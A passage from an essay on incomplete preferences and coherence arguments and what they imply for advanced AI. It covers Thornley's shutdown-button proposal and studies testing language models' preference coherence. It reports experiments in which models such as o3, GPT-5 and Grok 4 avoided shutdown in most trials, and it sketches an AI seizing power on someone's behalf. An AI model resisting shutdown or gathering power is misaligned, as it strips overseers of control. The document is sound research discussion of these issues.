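This assumes that people settle their gaps by waiting for an impulse or information. Someone with inertia settles them in favour of what she already has. If she holds the bet on E and her probabilities run from 0.4 to 0.6, she knows she would keep the bet rather than swap it for any lottery with up to a 60% chance of winning. Waiting would only cost her money, so she reports 0.6 as both figures. Someone with complete preferences who gave E a probability of 0.6 would report the same figures. The method therefore fails to detect the gaps of agents that inertia protects from money pumps.

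### What an Ohio election can show

Researchers often have only totals, such as votes or sales, and don't know what any individual would do in another situation. *Identification of Incomplete Preferences* (Beresteanu and Rigotti, 2021) shows that researchers can still learn something from these totals about gaps in people's preferences.

In this model, each option has a lower and an upper utility for each person. She strictly prefers one option to another when the first option's lower utility exceeds the second's upper utility, and she has a gap when the two ranges overlap. The model can't represent every set of transitive preferences, such as those of the agent with the flats when A, A-, B and B- are all available. But with only two options, this restriction makes no difference.

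The model was applied to two 2018 Ohio Supreme Court races, using votes from Lorain County. In one race, Donnelly won 66.2% of the vote and Baldwin 33.8%. Anyone who strictly preferred Donnelly would have voted for him, so at most 66.2% of voters had that preference, and at most 33.8% strictly preferred Baldwin. But we can't tell from these totals how many voters had gaps in their preferences, because all of them might have had a strict preference, or none might have.

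Ohio changes the order of the candidates' names from one precinct to the next. Beresteanu and Rigotti estimate that Donnelly got 67.5% of the vote where his name came first and 64.9% where it came second. If the order of names doesn't affect anyone's preferences, at most 64.9% of voters strictly preferred Donnelly and at most 32.5% strictly preferred Baldwin, so at least 2.6% (100 − 64.9 − 32.5) had no strict preference. In the other race, between Stewart and DeGenaro, the minimum is 3.3%.

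Many people who went to the polls also left these races blank. The ballot didn't show the candidates' parties, and only about 75% of those who turned out voted in each race, compared with 98.6% in the race for governor. If everyone who left the race blank was unable to compare the candidates, more than a quarter of those who turned out had gaps in their preferences. Beresteanu and Rigotti find this plausible because these people had already made the effort to go to the polls. But some may have been indifferent or stopped before reaching the end of the ballot.

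The lower figures of 2.6% and 3.3% don't depend on the blank votes, but they have problems too. Indifferent voters might also pick the first name, and Beresteanu and Rigotti exclude this possibility by assuming that no voter is exactly indifferent. They also leave statistical error for later work. The effect of name order varied a good deal between counties and was sometimes negative, and they suggest that factors they left out may be the reason.

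In their model, we can also predict much less once we allow for gaps. If everyone has complete preferences, making an option better can't reduce the share of people who choose it. But suppose that nobody can rank two brands of coffee, and 60% happen to buy the first. If the first brand improves slightly, everyone may still be unable to rank them, and only 50% may buy it next month. A fall in sales after a real improvement would be evidence against complete preferences, but gaps of this size are consistent with either a rise or a fall.

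A utility function that takes account of ballot order would fit the Ohio results without any gaps. Some voters might get extra utility from voting for the first name on the list, so that "Donnelly, listed first" and "Donnelly, listed second" are different outcomes for them. Beresteanu and Rigotti allow for small effects of this kind, and their conclusion holds as long as the order of names changes preferences less than it changes votes. But if the order may change preferences by any amount, no election results could rule this explanation out. To infer gaps from the data, we have to assume that voters care mainly about who wins.

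## What follows for predictions about capable AI systems?

To predict what an AI system will do, we also have to make assumptions about which differences between outcomes matter to it. Writers on AI risk often claim that advanced systems will care mainly about outcomes, such as how much money they have next month, and not about how they got there. They combine this with a second claim, that any system that pursues outcomes competently will look like a utility maximizer. Coherence arguments bear only on the second claim. Shah showed that if a system may care about anything in its history, then any behaviour fits some utility function.

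### Training that grades outcomes

In a comment on Shah's post, Yudkowsky replied that Shah had missed how the argument works in practice. He argued that almost any training environment scores a system on its later results, so strategies that go round in circles score poorly. Natural selection affects animals in a similar way, which is why most of them behave as if they ranked the things they want. An agent could in theory prefer going round in circles, but Yudkowsky thought this was irrelevant to what training and natural selection tend to produce.

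Another commenter answered that Yudkowsky had added a premise. To get from coherence to danger, we first need a reason to think that the system cares about outcomes. Training may well provide one. The commenter agreed that developers already train AI this way, especially when they reward models for answers that a computer can check. But this is a prediction about what developers will do, and people can argue for or against it without mentioning money pumps.

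The commenter's example was a classroom with a pretend stock market. The pupils don't care how much fake money they end up with, but they love making the prices match funny numbers such as 69 or 666. This market will be full of easy profits that nobody takes.

The reply was that these pupils will soon run out of money. A pupil who pays 69 for a share worth 50 loses 19 each time, and eventually the pupils who trade for profit will set the prices. This explains well how a market can become coherent when few of its members want it to be. But it requires that some pupils want the money and that traders who lose money also lose influence. If all the pupils prefer prices they find funny, the money just moves among them.

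Training on results could also produce complete preferences over whatever affects the score, even though no theorem about money pumps requires them. A training process that gives each result a single score ranks all the results it grades, like the earlier test by resale value, which only one trading policy passed. A system that treats two differently scored results as unranked will sometimes choose the lower-scoring one. Training doesn't create this pressure for features that don't affect the score.

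Competition may also constrain a system's preferences less than training does. In *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, the speaker J argues that systems in control of valuable resources tend to be hard to pump, because competitors would otherwise take the resources. He sees no equally strong reason for them to avoid preferences that depend on the path they have taken. The other speaker, N, replies that very powerful AI systems won't pass up free gains. Petersen's results suggest that both could be right, since an agent that plans ahead and remembers its options can have gaps in its preferences without passing up such gains.

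### A pressure towards coherence

In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) accepted that any behaviour fits some utility function but denied that this makes coherence arguments useless for prediction. An argument can show that some kinds of behaviour are more likely without ruling out any of them.

Her main point is that a system can look coherent without being coherent. She imagines a couple in each of two parked cars. The first couple are enjoying each other's company, while the second couple are stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but the second couple have a reason to settle their disagreement and drive off.

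Grace also describes an assistant bot that buys a gym membership for its user:

1. It takes the basic membership for $5 a week.
2. It upgrades for $7, which adds morning classes.
3. It accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings.

The user now pays $6 for a membership with morning classes she can't attend, when she could have had the basic one for $5. If the bot wants its user to have a good membership and more money, but weighs these aims inconsistently, it has a reason to change. An observer could instead say that the bot simply likes agreeing to things.

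A system with incoherent preferences might revise them itself, its designers or its training might revise them, or more coherent systems might outcompete it. Grace expects the result to be a more consistent version of the original system, rather than one that wants some exact sequence of twitches. She also expects it to pursue its goals more forcefully, because it will waste less effort undoing its own progress.

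One of Grace's examples is less convincing. A creature is indifferent to buying red balls at any price between ten and fifteen blue balls, and she thinks it will probably settle on twelve. But if small changes in price don't give the creature a preference, it has a gap in its preferences, and unlike the bot it doesn't have to lose anything. Any pressure to settle on one price would have to come from the memory and calculation that a single price saves.

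Grace's research group later listed conditions under which a system would become more coherent by its own efforts. According to AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), something like the following must be true:

- The system can detect the problem in its preferences.
- The likely losses are large enough to make it a priority.
- The prospect of loss motivates the system to change. It might instead conclude that losing money is good, because each step was good.
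- The system is able to alter its preferences.

AI Impacts concludes that the pressure exists but may be too weak to matter in many cases. For example, Grace notes that people still make inconsistent choices in the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles in which many people violate the independence axiom. In training, however, a system that wastes money gets a lower score whether or not it notices the flaw.

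In the comments on Grace's essay, the AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that she needs a way to identify preferences apart from behaviour, but falls back on behaviour to define them. Her view would then face Shah's original criticism. Ngo compared utilities to the health points that characters have in games. Such a measure might help doctors decide whom to treat first, but it would be a poor guide to building an artificial liver. Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI researcher, answered that an argument showing why good triage requires health points would still be a great advance, even if it left the word "damage" undefined.

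Ngo's objection makes it hard to test Grace's claim on a system whose workings we don't understand. But it doesn't refute the claim, since a system may contain real conflicts that nobody yet knows how to identify.

### What the utility function is about

LessWrong users later disagreed about what Yudkowsky takes utility functions to range over in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. One commenter defended the essay by arguing that each of its examples either states what the person wants or makes it obvious. For example, Robert, who makes decisions for a hospital, cares only about how many lives he saves. Yudkowsky even allows that someone could value the comfort of feeling certain, though he suggests it would be strange to put this first when lives are at stake.

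According to the defender, we use other evidence to narrow down a system's goals before we apply coherence arguments. For people, this evidence can come from introspection and what they tell us, and for an advanced AI, it can come from the fact that the system is useful for certain tasks and can overcome many different obstacles. The defender admitted having thought for a year or two that the arguments proved more than this.

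The critic suspected that Yudkowsky would agree if asked directly, but that he hadn't applied the point to the rest of his thinking about AI risk. Some of his devoted readers had certainly gotten the wrong impression.

Two coherent AI systems can behave very differently if their preferences have different domains. An AI that wants a certain person to be powerful in the distant future might lock her up somewhere safe, gather power for itself, and hand it over to her later. If it instead wants her to remain in power throughout, it presumably has to stay under her control.

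A third participant expected advanced AI systems to have utilities over whole histories, but warned against taking too much comfort from this. They argued that we should try to write down a safe preference over histories, rather than just say that one is possible, because it may turn out to be so complicated that training is unlikely to produce it. This is a fair challenge, but it depends on what training produces, and coherence alone gives us no reason to expect either of the two systems.

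### Gaps as a safety feature

In the comments on Thornley's post about coherence theorems, Habryka said it was reasonable to assume complete preferences and challenged Thornley to describe a capable, useful system that lacks them. Thornley has proposed building such a system. He thinks earlier attempts to design an agent that would accept being shut down failed because researchers considered only agents with complete preferences.

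Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out Thornley's formal version of the difficulty. An agent can leave its shutdown button alone, reduce the chance that someone presses it, or increase that chance. Thornley assumes that the agent:

- has transitive preferences that don't depend on which other options are available;
- prefers a higher chance of a result it likes better;
- doesn't mind when probability moves between results it regards as equally good;
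- predicts its later choices by backward induction;
- doesn't care about interference with the button for its own sake.

Such an agent will try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers the outcome it expects without a press, and it will press the button itself if it prefers the outcome it expects with one.

Suppose a robot collects coins, and blocking the button costs it one coin:

| Action | Chance of early shutdown | Coins if shut down early | Coins otherwise |
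|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 30% | 2 | 10 |
| Block the button | 10% | 1 | 9 |

A robot that maximizes expected coins blocks the button, because blocking it yields 8.2 coins on average (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 9), while leaving it alone yields 7.6 (0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 10).

Thornley proposes giving the robot preferences only between histories of the same length. It would prefer ten coins to nine in a long run, and two to one in a short run, but it would have no preference between any short run and any long one.

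This gap alone doesn't stop the robot from blocking the button. We could represent its preferences by a set of utility functions, each equal to the number of coins plus a bonus b for a long run, where b can be any positive or negative number. Blocking the button then changes expected utility by 0.6 + 0.2b, which is positive when b is above −3 and negative when it is below. Since the sign differs across the functions, the robot's preferences permit both blocking the button and not blocking it.

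Thornley therefore also wants the agent to be neutral about length, so that it won't accept a loss to shift probability between short and long runs. A neutral robot compares the two actions separately for each length. It gets one more coin in either case if it leaves the button alone, so it does.

To train such agents, Thornley and colleagues reduce the reward when an agent repeats a length it has already chosen. In a simplified version, an agent plays two rounds. In each round it chooses a length and can earn 1 point by collecting all the coins available in a run of that length. If it chooses the same length twice, it can earn only 0.9 points in the second round. It doesn't remember the earlier round, so its best policy is to choose each length half the time, which earns 1.95 points on average. Always choosing the same length earns 1.9. The agent also has a reason to collect every coin,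 whichever length it chooses.

But choosing at random doesn't prove that an agent has a gap in its preferences, because in training it maximizes a single score over the whole series of rounds. A better test would be to add a coin to the long runs and see whether the agent starts to prefer them. Wentworth's worry about trammelling also applies, since an agent that settled on a fixed exchange rate between short and long runs would again have a reason to interfere with the button.

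Thorstad argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem impose a high "safety tax", meaning that they make models perform worse, and he doubts that the case for accepting this loss is strong enough. His dog would like to eat something disgusting but drops it when asked, and the natural explanation is that preferences can be conditional on a request. Similarly, an agent with complete preferences might prefer to keep working unless someone asks it to stop. To describe that agent with a utility function, we have to let the request affect how good an outcome is, so this reply also depends on what the utilities range over.

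The evidence on today's models is mixed. Thorstad describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next one would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced this to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by also explaining how to comply. So clear instructions can greatly reduce shutdown resistance without any gaps in a model's preferences, at least in a task where nothing serious is at stake.

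*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) sets a different target. In its model, each of the system's acts includes a decision about whether to shut down. Blocking shutdown should always be a dominated option when shutting down is the right decision, and causing shutdown should always be dominated when it isn't. A neutral agent doesn't need to know which decision is right, because it won't give up anything to influence whether the shutdown button is pressed.

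### Do language models' choices fit one utility function?

Several studies have tried to test whether the preferences of language models are coherent. *Utility Engineering* (2025) had models choose between outcomes in pairs and fitted a utility, with some random noise, to each outcome. As models got larger, the fitted utilities predicted their choices more accurately and the models violated transitivity less often.

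*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) later applied the same kind of test to seven models, fitting utilities for religions, animals, countries and policies. The utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting, and at least 88.9% for every model in every area. The study then used the rankings in behavioural experiments, and its subtitle refers to a "utility-behavior gap".

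A score of 94.4% is compatible with a fair number of preferential gaps. If the fitted utilities correctly predicted every choice between options a model ranked, and half of its other choices, about 11% of the pairs could be unranked. If a model always resolved its gaps in the same way, the utilities would predict those choices too, and we couldn't infer from the score how many gaps it had.

*Incoherent Values?* (2026) used a harder test, systematically varying the statements to see whether a model's preferences carried over to new cases. On this test, models were less coherent than *Utility Engineering* had suggested, and their coherence depended more on whether they reasoned before answering than on their size.

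Tests of the individual axioms have a similar weakness. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), models chose between investment portfolios by producing a single token (a unit of text). Most scored nearly perfectly on completeness, and transitivity scores ranged from 0.957 to 1.000. But all except one of the open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, tended to favour the first portfolio listed. As with the Ohio ballots, the models might have had gaps in their preferences, been indifferent, or liked the first position.

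Some measures of completeness don't separate these possibilities. *Utility Engineering* treats a model's preferences as more complete when the model is less indifferent and answers consistently under different wordings, though it acknowledges that the resulting preferences might be random. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) asks each question twice, with the options in a different order. It counts a violation of completeness if the model changes its answer or calls the options "incomparable", so a careless model is scored the same as one that reports a gap in its preferences.

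*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) comes closer to detecting gaps. Suppose a model picks flat A over A- 95% of the time and A- over B half of the time. If its choices came from a single ranking plus random noise, it would have to pick A over B at least 95% of the time. But if it sometimes judged by space and sometimes by quiet, it might pick A over B only half of the time. The study found significant violations of this condition in every model and dataset it tested, which a single ranking with random noise could not explain.

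This resembles the sweetening test, because improving A- to A does not make the model prefer it to B. But the result doesn't show that the models have stable gaps in their preferences. A model that switches between two complete rankings from one question to the next could produce the same pattern, and it could also trade A for B and then B for A-. An experimenter would have to offer sequences of trades to distinguish the two explanations.

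Two other studies are about somebody else's preferences. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) had six models judge how much a person would pay for things such as flights, apartments and hotels. No single utility function could reproduce the answers, which had large and persistent inconsistencies. These inconsistencies are a problem for anyone who uses a model to act on a customer's behalf, but they don't show what the model itself prefers.

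*Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models could compare two bundles of goods using a description of someone's preferences. In one set of tests, two models got every comparison right when the description settled it, but almost never gave the correct answer, "can't decide", when the description left the bundles unranked. If models so rarely recognize a gap in a description, we can't rely on them to report gaps in their own preferences.

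Changing the stakes and watching what a model does would be more informative. *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) uses a game in which a model can take 1, 2 or 3 points, but taking 3 also brings a period of shutdown, whose length is rated from 0 to 10 in the prompt. An experimenter could run the sweetening test by finding a rating at which the model sometimes takes 3 points and sometimes 2, then slightly raising the 3-point prize. But the model is also told to maximize its points, so an experimenter would have to drop that instruction before treating the choices as evidence of the model's preferences.
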